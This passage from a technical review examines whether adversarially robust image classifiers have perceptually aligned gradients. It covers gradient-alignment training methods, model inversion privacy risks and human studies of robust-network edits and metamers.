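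The planted features are also unusually easy. A digit in strong black and white stays recognizable under a sizeable attack, so a network can become robust without losing any feature and still classify 99.99% of the images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues was about four points less accurate than the standard one, which suggests it lost features that helped on ordinary photographs. The BlockMNIST result, where only the gradient changes, may therefore be a special case.

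The planted datasets differ most from real ones in how the background relates to the class. Both planted datasets include a distractor, a part of the image that is unrelated to the class by design. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that many real datasets have no such part. When a dataset has many varied classes, the background often helps to predict the label, so even the best possible classifier should respond to it. In such cases, their theorem that optimal gradients leave out the distractor gives no reason to expect gradients to highlight only the object.

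### Shape, texture and background

Researchers have also altered real photographs to see which visible features robust networks use. In a 2020 review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues considered it unconfirmed that robust networks' internal representations are closer to human intuition. One version of that idea is that these networks rely more on shape and less on texture.

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) tested how much robust networks rely on texture and shape. They made test images that keep one and destroy the other. For example, style transfer replaces an object's texture but keeps its outline, while cutting an image into patches and shuffling them keeps the texture but breaks up the outline. They compared the accuracy of standard and robust networks on these images and concluded that adversarial training makes networks rely less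 on texture and more on shape.

The attack gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a fur texture varies by 4/255 above and below its average brightness, while the edge of the animal separates two areas that differ by 100/255. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can reverse the texture, but the edge keeps a contrast of at least 84/255. A robust network can therefore depend on the edge but not on the fur texture, which would explain why its gradients follow outlines. A coarse texture with strong contrast, such as a zebra's stripes, would also survive the attack, so the distinction is between strong and weak patterns.

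Strong patterns also occur in backgrounds. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarially trained classifiers rely on backgrounds more than standard ones do. They also analysed a linear model with "core" features, which belong to the object, and "spurious" features, which tend to occur with it. Training with an ℓ2 budget increased the model's reliance on spurious features, while training with an ℓ∞ budget did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

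A regression with two inputs shows how this happens. The core feature equals the label y exactly, and the spurious feature equals y plus noise of variance 1. Ordinary least squares gives the weights (1, 0), ignoring the spurious feature. Adding a penalty of 0.5 times the squared length of the weights, as a stand-in for ℓ2 robustness training, gives (0.55, 0.18). A quarter of the total weight is now on the spurious feature, because spreading the weight over two related features makes the gradient shorter. Spreading the weight does not reduce the ℓ∞ counterpart, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, when both features have the same scale.

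This result is compatible with the planted-feature experiments, because adding weight to an unrelated patch or letter does not help the network classify the image. But it also means that if cows usually stand on grass in photographs, a robust network's gradient for "cow" may contain clearly recognisable grass. The gradient would then accurately show what the network responds to, even though some of that is not part of the cow.

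## Interventions: training networks to have aligned gradients

Robust networks have aligned gradients, but the alignment may either contribute to the robustness or only accompany it. Researchers can test this by training networks for alignment without any attacks, then attacking them. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues did this on MNIST and got part of the robustness that adversarial training gives. Later experiments used photographs, larger networks and stronger attacks. Several found a substantial gain in robustness, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the gradients looking like meaningful image changes.

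### A loss on the gradient's direction

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, add one term for each class k to the cross-entropy loss:

L = L_CE(x, y) + λ · Σₖ [1 − cos(∇ₓzₖ(x), g(x, k))].

The vector g(x, k) is a target gradient that shows how the image x should change to look more like class k. The loss term for class k is zero when the gradient of that class's score points in exactly the same direction as the target. Training uses only unperturbed images. The cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, so the loss does not directly reward short gradients.

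Nobody knows the correct gradient for a photograph, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three of them use the difference rₖ − x, where rₖ is an image that represents class k:

- **One image:** rₖ is a single training image of the class, chosen arbitrarily.
- **Class mean:** rₖ is the average of all training images of the class.
- **Nearest neighbour:** rₖ is the image closest to x in a limited sample from the class.

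The first two targets have the form rₖ − x, which is the gradient of −½‖x − rₖ‖². A network whose gradients matched these targets everywhere, in length as well as direction, would therefore choose the class whose representative rₖ is closest to x, apart from a constant preference for some classes. That would be a crude classifier of photographs. But the loss compares only directions, and only at the training images, so the network has enough freedom to fit the labels.

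The fourth source is a diffusion model trained both with and without class labels. The method reverses classifier guidance by subtracting ∇ₓ log p(x) from ∇ₓ log p(x | k), which leaves ∇ₓ log p(k | x) as the target for the classifier's gradient. In terms of the denoiser D, the target is [D(x, σ, k) − D(x, σ)]/σ², where the numerator is the difference between the clean images it estimates with and without the label k. Ganz and colleagues chose a medium noise level because at low levels the two estimates are almost identical and their difference means little, while at high levels the target depends little on x.

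### How robust the aligned networks were

They first checked that large targeted perturbations produced recognisable features of the target class, then measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percentages.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, ℓ2 0.5 | ResNet-18, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Vision transformer, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
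| One image | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 | 15.47 |
| Class mean | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 | 13.73 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 | 13.91 |
| Diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 | 61.02 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 | 42.99 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 | 42.80 |

The one-image result is the most informative. Its targets come from ten photographs, so the ResNet-18 could not have inherited robustness from a robust network or image generator, yet it kept 46.63% accuracy under ℓ2 attack. An arbitrary photograph of a horse has little in common, pixel by pixel, with most other photographs of horses. Such targets still worked as well as the class mean, which suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on a good picture of the class.

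The diffusion model gave better results, but its targets also contain extra information about the classes. With these targets, the vision transformer's clean accuracy rose from 80.51% to 85.75%, so it learned something from them that it had not learned from the labels alone. The transformer's large lead over adversarial training is also partly because adversarial training works poorly for transformers trained from scratch on a small dataset.

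Ganz and colleagues found gains on three other datasets. STL has only 5,000 training images (96 × 96 pixels), too few for adversarial training to work well. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy on STL was 65.96% with diffusion targets, 58.90% with class means and about 46% with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 29.25% with diffusion targets and 30.51% with ℓ2 adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, diffusion targets raised robust accuracy from 2.37% to 25.21%. Robust accuracy was between 36% and 42% for four more networks trained on CIFAR-10, three of them convolutional and one with neither convolutions nor attention.

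Increasing λ made the gradients more aligned and the networks more robust. Under attacks with twice the usual ℓ2 budget, the diffusion-trained ResNet-18 had 30.43% accuracy, compared with 25.26% and 18.81% for the adversarially trained ones. But at twice the usual ℓ∞ budget, its accuracy was 1.92%, compared with 8.02% for the ℓ∞-trained network.

Combining the alignment loss with adversarial training gave smaller gains. For ℓ2 training, robust accuracy rose from 60.82% to 61.73%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.25 points. Ganz and colleagues also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its perturbed copy. The alignment loss raised its robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%. That starting point is low, however. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) lists 53.08% for TRADES with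 the same architecture, budget and attack. It is therefore uncertain whether the alignment loss would improve a TRADES network that already reached that accuracy.

The method ran about twice as fast as adversarial training with seven-step PGD, not counting the time to train the diffusion model and produce the targets.

### Why a loss on direction also shortens the gradient

Ganz and colleagues contrast their loss with penalties on gradient length, which also make networks robust, but an alignment loss can also work by shortening the gradient. In the two-pixel example from the manifold theory, an alignment loss with the data direction as its target would remove the perpendicular part that standard training leaves in the weights. The score at the image would stay at 1, but the gradient's length would fall from 1.28 to 1, which would move the boundary further from the image. All of the added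 robustness in this example comes from the shorter gradient, even though the loss has no term for length.

A toy experiment by Ganz and colleagues works the same way. They placed two classes along a line in the plane, so every nearest-neighbour target also lay along that line. Standard training put the boundary very close to the data, and the network had 0% accuracy under PGD attack. Training with the alignment loss raised this to 75.5%.

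Etmann and colleagues define linearised robustness as a score difference divided by the length of its gradient, so it does not depend on the gradient's direction. To first order, alignment can therefore improve robustness only by raising this ratio, with a larger score difference or a shorter gradient. A good direction helps because the network can then separate the classes without a long gradient. Alignment might also keep the network closer to linear at greater distances from the image.

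Gradient length alone is a misleading control for the same reason. A network with a score difference of 6 and a gradient of length 2 has its boundary at distance 6/2 = 3. Another with a score difference of 2 and a gradient of length 1 has its boundary at distance 2/1 = 2, so the network with the longer gradient is more robust. Ganz and colleagues report neither gradient lengths nor the ratio of score difference to gradient length.

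### Copying a robust network's saliency maps

Targets can also come from a network that is already robust. Ganz and colleagues reject this approach as circular because the targets depend on earlier adversarial training. It can still be used to test the narrower question of whether the target's content matters, if the experiment includes targets with no meaningful content.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) ran that comparison in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. Their loss rewards a high cosine similarity between the gradient of the correct class's score and a target map, and penalises the gradient's length. They took the target maps from robust or standard networks, as plain gradients or SmoothGrad averages, and set small values to zero. For one set of targets, they shuffled the pixels of the robust network's SmoothGrad maps.

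Noack and colleagues also tested a penalty on the length of all the score gradients, regardless of direction. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) introduced this penalty as a second phase of training. Noack and colleagues used an estimate that takes less computation, from *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019). The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent under 40-step PGD.

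| Training | Clean | ℓ2 80/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00 | 11.84 | 0.74 |
| Length penalty only | 85.41 | 58.96 | 32.27 |
| Standard network's gradients | 81.43 | 45.04 | 16.69 |
| Standard network's SmoothGrad maps | 84.39 | 53.84 | 28.00 |
| Robust network's SmoothGrad maps, shuffled | 85.70 | 58.20 | 29.19 |
| Robust network's gradients | 85.39 | 62.45 | 39.93 |
| Robust network's SmoothGrad maps | 85.69 | 63.71 | 46.64 |
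| Adversarial training (the robust network) | 90.34 | 75.14 | 59.43 |

Shuffled maps contain no picture, but training on them raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 0.74% to 29.19%. Unshuffled maps added another 17 points, so the arrangement of the pixels also matters. Targets from a standard network did worse than the shuffled maps. This fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that standard gradients contain brittle features, which a student network could pick up by copying those gradients.

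Shuffling a map removes its meaning, but it also turns broad, connected areas into pixel noise, and a network that matches such noise is sensitive to fine patterns. Noack and colleagues did not try giving each image the map of a different image, which would keep the smoothness and remove only the match between map and image.

Noack and colleagues measured gradient lengths. Networks trained with the length penalty had shorter gradients than those trained on saliency maps but were less robust. On MNIST, shuffling a larger share of each map's pixels made the gradients shorter and the networks less robust. They conclude that something besides gradient length affects robustness. A simple possible explanation, based on the ratio above, is that a network that has to match a useless direction may also have smaller score differences. Consistent with this, clean accuracy on MNIST fell slightly as they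 shuffled more pixels, from 98.13% to 97.37%.

SmoothGrad targets usually worked better than plain gradients. On MNIST, under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the network trained on SmoothGrad maps had an accuracy of 41.22%, compared with 32.07% for the robust network that supplied the maps. Noack and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability itself contributes to robustness. But a SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a noise-averaged model, which is smoother than the original network, and training on such maps may have made the new network somewhat smoother too.

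### Teachers and their gradients

Two more methods use a robust teacher. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019), Chan, Tay and Ong use input gradients to transfer robustness from one network to another. Sarkar and colleagues build on this by training a student network in two phases. In the first phase, the student learns to match the teacher's score gradient for the correct class. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the student's gradients from the teacher's, while the student learns to produce gradients that the discriminator can't distinguish. In the second phase, the student's loss gradient has to match a version of the teacher's gradient map that keeps only the strongest pixels, starting with the top 90% and ending with the top 50%.

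On CIFAR-10, the student had 90.63% clean accuracy and 54.71% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, compared with 87.25% and 44.04% for ordinary adversarial training. The student was trained without perturbed images, so its ten-point lead under AutoAttack is surprising and worth replicating independently.

This is weak evidence about whether alignment causes robustness, though, because all the teachers had gone through adversarial training at some stage. When Sarkar and colleagues used a teacher adversarially trained on Tiny ImageNet and then fine-tuned on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 59.59% to 46.60%. They had no standard teacher for comparison. Their loss also includes the squared distance between the student's and teacher's gradients, so the student learns to match the length of the teacher's gradients as well as their direction. Since robust networks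 have short gradients, the student learns short ones too.

The reported saving in time, from 30 hours for adversarial training to 6 hours for training the student, also depends on already having a trained teacher.

### When a stronger attack removes the gain

In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019), an early attempt to do without a teacher, Chan, Tay and colleagues trained classifiers so that their input gradients would resemble images. A small extra network transforms the gradient, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the result from real training images. They concluded that more image-like gradients can make a network more robust, though the measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack.

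Sarkar and colleagues report results for a version that also used one-step adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, it had 67.20% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, compared with 56.22% for ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy fell to 50.00% under PGD with five steps, 27.60% with ten and 15.50% with twenty. Under AutoAttack it had 0.26% accuracy, compared with 44.04% for ordinary adversarial training, so it was not robust, regardless of how its gradients looked. The one-step attacks used in its training may be partly responsible, since they can produce such false robustness on their own.

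This is a reason to be cautious about Noack and colleagues' absolute accuracies, which they measured only with PGD. Their comparisons between targets are more trustworthy if a stronger attack would lower all the accuracies by similar amounts. Ganz and colleagues' results don't rely on PGD alone.

### Penalising length on unperturbed images

If alignment is a by-product of short gradients, then a network trained only to have short gradients should also have aligned ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested such a penalty on the full ImageNet dataset. Their loss is

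0.8 · L_CE + 1.2 · (ε/s) · ‖∇ₓL_CE‖₁,

where ε is 4/255 and s = 0.225 adjusts for the scaling of the network's inputs. Apart from the weights, this is the first-order form of ℓ∞ adversarial training. The network sees no perturbed images.

A Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, had 77.78% clean accuracy and 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255 when trained with the penalty. Adversarial training with three-step PGD gave 77.20% and 56.12%. The penalty therefore achieved 92% of the robust accuracy in about 63% of the time per batch (1.85 seconds compared with 2.94).

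Earlier work had found such penalties much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the difference largely to the activation function. They replaced the ReLU units of a ResNet-50 with GELU units, which have a similar shape but no kink. With the penalty, the ReLU network reached only 16.94% clean and 6.82% robust accuracy, while the GELU network reached 60.34% and 30.00%. Adversarial training gave similar robust accuracy with both activations (31.60% with ReLU and 32.64% with GELU).

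To see why, suppose a ReLU unit has an input weight of 5 and a total input just below zero. Its gradient at the image is 0, so the penalty has nothing to reduce, but a tiny change to the image switches the unit on and the gradient jumps to 5. A GELU unit has about half its full slope near zero, so its gradient at the image is already about 2.5, which the penalty can reduce. This may also explain why Gong and colleagues got no structured maps when they replaced their attack with a direct penalty.

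The robustness appears to be real. Adding more attacks to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points, and doubling the number of attack steps lowered it by 0.02. Perturbations made with the network's own gradients were more effective against it than perturbations made for the adversarially trained network. We wouldn't expect this if its own gradients were misleading.

The remaining gap to adversarial training grows with the perturbation size, from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 4.54 points at 4/255. Both networks have similarly small gradients at the unperturbed image, but the gradients grow faster along the direction of an attack in the network trained with the penalty, because its training doesn't control them there.

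The penalty also produced aligned gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the logarithm of the gradient's strength at each pixel with the logarithm of the edge strength there. The average correlation was −0.45 for the standard network and +0.56 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained ones. The loss has no term for edges or objects, so this is good evidence that controlling the gradient's size is enough to align it with the image.

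### Aligning gradients with edges

The same researchers also tried the reverse, training a network to align its gradients with edges without penalizing the gradients' length. The target is an edge map, the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical brightness changes at each pixel. At each training step, the loss compares this map with the score gradient of one class, usually one to which the network assigns a high probability. The resulting Swin Transformer had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is about 60% of the AutoAttack accuracy that adversarial training achieved.

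Two variations on a GELU ResNet-50 failed. The table gives the cosine similarity between each version's input gradients and the edge map, and each version's accuracy under ten-step PGD at ℓ∞ 4/255.

| Gradient aligned with the edge map | Cosine | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | – | 75.05% | 1.04% |
| Class score, with signs | 0.74 | 57.51% | 25.46% |
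| Class score, absolute values | 0.96 | 74.43% | 2.80% |
| Loss | 0.00 | 74.21% | 1.21% |
| None (adversarial training) | – | 59.38% | 38.22% |

The absolute-value version shows that a network can have an image-like saliency map without being robust. Its map matched the edges almost perfectly, but the network had very little robustness. The gradient had the right size at each pixel, but its sign often flipped between neighbouring pixels. A saliency map that shows only absolute values would hide these flips.

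Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues read the successful version as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, but the choice of target makes that doubtful. An edge map is never negative and is the same for every class, so a perfectly aligned gradient would look like the image but be useless for editing it, since following it would brighten the same edges whether the goal was a dog or a truck. Unlike the absolute-value version, the successful version produces a gradient whose sign stays the same across neighbouring pixels. The benefit may therefore come from suppressing fine noise, and training on the edges of a different photograph would test this.

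A shared target also lets the network reduce part of the loss without becoming more robust. Adding the same function to every class score can align all the score gradients with the edges while leaving the predictions unchanged. This seems to have happened to some extent in the edge-trained network, where the correlation with edges was +0.61 for the score gradient but only +0.39 for the loss gradient, which the shared function can't affect. In the penalised and adversarially trained networks, the two correlations were almost equal.

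The targets rₖ − x used by Ganz and colleagues have a similar weakness, because they all contain the same −x. Their diffusion targets share much less across classes, since the gradients of log p(k | x), weighted by the class probabilities, sum to zero. This may be one reason the diffusion targets worked better.

### Controls that the studies lack

No study combined all the controls needed to isolate the effect of what the gradients depict.

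| Study | Targets free of any robust network | Meaningless targets for comparison | Gradient length reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganz and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Noack and colleagues | No | Yes, shuffled pixels | Yes | No |
| Sarkar and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, edge maps | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Diffusion targets are also a borderline case in the first column. The diffusion model had no adversarial training, but it learned from noisy images, and the gradient it supplies is that of a classifier of noisy images. Training on noise is another way to make classifiers robust.

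The one-image method would be the easiest to extend. Researchers could replace the ten photographs with ten blurred noise patterns, one per class, and keep everything else the same. If robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed near 47%, the content of the targets would hardly matter, but if it fell sharply, recognisable content would account for some of the robustness. In either case, researchers could use the ratio of score difference to gradient length to check whether the effect goes beyond the first-order account.

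### Aligned gradients can reveal training images

Training for alignment may also reduce privacy. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a classifier tries to reconstruct what its private training images of a class look like, such as a particular person's face. Recent attacks search only among the outputs of an image generator, which keeps the results realistic.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that when the search is restricted in this way, only the part of the classifier's loss gradient that lies along the generator's manifold affects the reconstruction. They measured this part as a share of the gradient's length, as Bordt and colleagues did for digits. In standard networks, this share was only slightly larger than for a random vector, so most of the gradient contributed nothing to the search.

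They then trained classifiers to keep their input gradients close to an estimated manifold of natural images. As predicted, these classifiers were more vulnerable to inversion. Adversarial training also moves gradients towards the manifold, so robust networks may reveal more about their training images than standard ones. This would matter most for classifiers trained on faces or medical scans.

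## Human studies: whether people perceive the changes that robust gradients indicate

Most of the evidence so far comes from measurements on networks or from pictures that the researchers judged themselves, but whether a gradient is "perceptually meaningful" is a question about people. The phrase covers three outcomes, and one can hold without another. People may like a saliency map because it looks clear and resembles the object. A map may be faithful, meaning it correctly shows what the network's output depends on. And an edit that follows the gradient may change what people see in the image.

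### Mistakes that people find reasonable

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) ran the earliest of these studies, a pilot with 11 people, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They compared a standard network, a network trained with a gradient penalty and a "distilled" network, which learns from the softened outputs of an earlier network. For the pilot, they penalized the gradient of how far the predictions are from a uniform guess, not the gradient of the ordinary loss.

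The participants saw attacked MNIST digits or attacked photographs of house numbers. All the networks misclassified every image as the attacker's target digit. The participants didn't know the original digit. They typed the two answers they thought a reasonable classifier would most likely give, or "N/A" if no digit was plausible.

| Outcome | Standard network | Distilled network | Gradient penalty |
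|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: people chose the target first | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: reasonable mistake | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| House numbers: people chose the target first | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| House numbers: reasonable mistake | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

People found the penalised network's mistakes the most reasonable on both datasets, but the evidence is weak. If each participant judged 30 images, each percentage is based on about 55 judgements, so the 16.4% represents nine images. The differences in reasonable mistakes between the penalised and standard networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. A mistake also counted as reasonable if the participant typed "N/A", so an attack that merely made the digit unrecognisable would have scored well.

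The changes can also differ in size between networks. The MNIST attack alters a few pixels at a time until the network predicts the target class, so it can alter an image more when the network is harder to fool. People might then notice the change because it is larger, not because its direction is better.

The human study didn't include adversarially trained networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez judged the gradients of such networks by eye and found them only slightly more interpretable than those of standard networks. But they used only a one-step attack in training, so the adversarially trained networks may not have been very robust.

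### Edits that change what people report

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran a much larger experiment and controlled the size of the changes. They recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each trial, a participant saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The researchers had altered the photographs by following the loss gradients of either a standard ResNet-50 or one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1, 3 or 10.

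Most of the results concern edits with an ℓ2 length of up to 30. On a 224 × 224 image, an edit of length 30 typically changes each pixel value by about 8% of the brightness range. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same measure, and the researchers estimated that random changes of length 30 don't affect how well people recognize images.

When the edits only had to move an image away from its original class, those made with the network trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. Edits from the standard network had almost no effect. This test alone can't distinguish a meaningful change from damage to the object, so Gaziv and colleagues also edited each photograph towards each of the other eight categories. With the same robust network, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The standard network's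 edits again had no effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target category within the same budget. The robust network's gradient therefore gave a much more efficient change than mixing two pictures.

Training at a larger budget didn't always help. The network trained at a budget of 3 shifted people's answers more than the one trained at 1, and was slightly more efficient than the one trained at 10. This resembles the peak at intermediate robustness that Srinivas and colleagues found with a diffusion model, though only three budgets were compared here. Networks trained with ℓ∞ attacks also shifted people's answers significantly less than those trained with ℓ2 attacks, which suggests that the training norm affects how well gradients work as edits.

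The starting image mattered less than one might expect, with success rates of 51% for pictures of the same categories from another source, 55% for arbitrary photographs and 70% for uniform noise. The result for noise seems to conflict with the noise-like samples that Salvatore and colleagues obtained from robust networks. But participants had to choose one of nine answers, so a faint hint of the right category could be enough, and the researchers who ran the experiment note that many of the images made from noise were unconvincing.

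People were still less sensitive than the networks. They typically needed a perturbation about twice as large to be disrupted as often as a second robust network trained from different random weights. The edits also took hundreds of gradient steps or more, so the experiment shows that following a robust gradient leads to changes people see, but doesn't test whether they would understand a single gradient displayed as a picture.

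### Edits that help people recognise and learn

If robust gradients show what distinguishes a class, following them towards the correct class should make an image easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, tested this with 62 people, who sorted photographs into 16 kinds of animal after seeing each for 17 milliseconds. The researchers edited photographs to raise the correct class's score in an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

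People's accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% at an ℓ2 budget of 20, so they made about a third fewer mistakes. Three ordinary tools for enhancing contrast and lighting changed the images more on average but had no significant effect on accuracy. Damage to the images would explain a fall in accuracy more easily than it explains the rise in accuracy seen here. The comparison doesn't include edits from a standard network, but those had no effect on people in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues.

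Talbot and colleagues then used the edits to teach people unfamiliar categories. Participants practised on 128 images with feedback and then took a test on 40 new, unmodified images. For one group, the edits to the practice images started strong, weakened, and finally disappeared. Control groups had about 60 participants each, and all other conditions had about 30.

| Practice images | Moth species, test accuracy | Skin lesions, test accuracy |
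|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47% | 38% |
| Edited, strongest edits first | 58% | 45% |
| Edited, shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Edited, with easier images first | 60% | 47% |

Guessing would give 25% in both tasks. In the last row, the network also selected images that people would probably find easy, but adding this selection wasn't significantly better than the edits alone. Because the test images were unmodified, the edits must have taught people something about the real categories, or directed their attention to it. For one moth species, the edits enlarged a distinctive spot on the wing.

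Editing an image towards what is typical of a class can also hide how much the class varies. With large budgets, different benign moles all turned into smooth, uniform blobs. These blobs contrast clearly with melanoma but would be a poor guide to what benign moles look like in a clinic.

### Attacks that mislead people too

These edits used much larger budgets than the usual robustness tests. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports a small study at the standard CIFAR-10 budget, ℓ∞ 8/255. AutoAttack fooled the paper's most robust network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified these attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images.

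The researchers called an attacked image invalid unless at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these (about 280), most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had apparently made the image look like another class to both people and the network. In most of the other invalid images, the object was just unclear.

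Assuming people correctly classify every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Robust accuracy therefore counts some answers as errors even though people would agree with them. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

It is less clear how much of this is due to robust training. The raters knew the purpose of the study, the images were selected from those that had already fooled the network, and the study included no images attacked through a standard network for comparison. The results agree with those of Gaziv and colleagues, and they show that a change can alter what people see even at a budget that researchers often treat as imperceptible.

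### Images that a network treats as equal

A network could respond to the same changes as people and still ignore other changes that people find important. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested for this with model metamers. A metamer is an image that produces almost the same activations as a natural image at some stage of a network, although its pixels may be very different. They made each one as follows:

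1. Record the activations of a photograph at the chosen stage.
2. Start a new image from white noise.
3. Follow the gradient with respect to the pixels until the new image's activations match those of the photograph.
4. Keep the result only if the match is far closer than between random pairs of images and the network assigns both to the same class.

All later stages then match too, because they receive the same input. If human vision discarded all the information that the network discards, people would put the metamer in the same category as the photograph.

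About 20 people took part in each experiment and sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from the early stages of ten standard networks, but their accuracy fell towards chance for the last stages, where most metamers looked like noise. Late-stage metamers remained hard to recognise when networks were trained without class labels or trained to rely less on texture.

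Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable in all five networks tested. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared above 0.85, meaning that the training method accounted for more than 85% of the variation not explained by the other factors in the analysis. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't give this benefit. Adding a preference for smooth images to the search made a standard network's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did. The advantage of robust networks therefore isn't only that their images contain less fine noise.

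Even so, people still recognised late-stage metamers from robust networks less well than they recognised photographs. Feather and colleagues point out that having people choose among 16 categories makes their performance look better than it is, because they can often guess correctly from a severely distorted picture.

These results are compatible with the successful edits. Suppose a person judges an image by *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are visible features, while a robust network uses only *a*. An edit that raises *a* by 2 shifts both judgements by 2, so the person sees the change that the gradient indicates. But a metamer only has to keep *a* unchanged, so it can lower *b* by 2, which changes the person's judgement without affecting the network's. Robust gradients can therefore point towards changes that people see, even though the network does not use much of what people use.

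More robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers either. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this mainly reflected the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. In another comparison, two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but the one designed to reduce aliasing (the false patterns that appear when an image is shrunk without blurring it first) had much more recognisable metamers. Adversarial training seems to help in some way beyond making networks robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* also distinguishes robustness from alignment with human perception.

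Part of the mismatch seems to be specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised a network's metamers best when other networks could recognise them too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) applies this idea by switching between several networks during the search, so that the image can't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. It reports that late-stage metamers from groups of both standard and robust networks were recognisable, while those from single networks were not.

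The search method also affects which images are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients for images that a network treats as equal to an original photograph. For the late stages of standard networks, other networks classified these images far more accurately than ordinary metamers, even though the images were further from the photograph. A standard network therefore treats some recognisable images as equal too, and a gradient search from white noise may fail to find them. The result still needs a test with people, because only networks classified the images.

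### Maps that people prefer

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps. Each student rated maps for 20 images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The maps showed the gradient of the predicted class's score in three networks: a standard one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an added block that blurs its early feature maps. The researchers didn't tell the students which network had produced each map.

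Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also chose the most comprehensible map in side-by-side comparisons. The last two columns give the maps' faithfulness on a test called ROAD, which removes the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how much the network's performance drops. Higher values mean a more faithful map.

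| Network | Enough information | Trust | Preferred | ROAD, Fashion-MNIST | ROAD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Adversarially trained, with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training had a large effect, raising both ratings by slightly more than one standard deviation, but they still reached only about 3, the neutral middle of the scale. Blurring made the maps more popular but hardly changed trust. Participants often called the standard maps too noisy, and some described the maps from adversarially trained models as sharper but incomplete.

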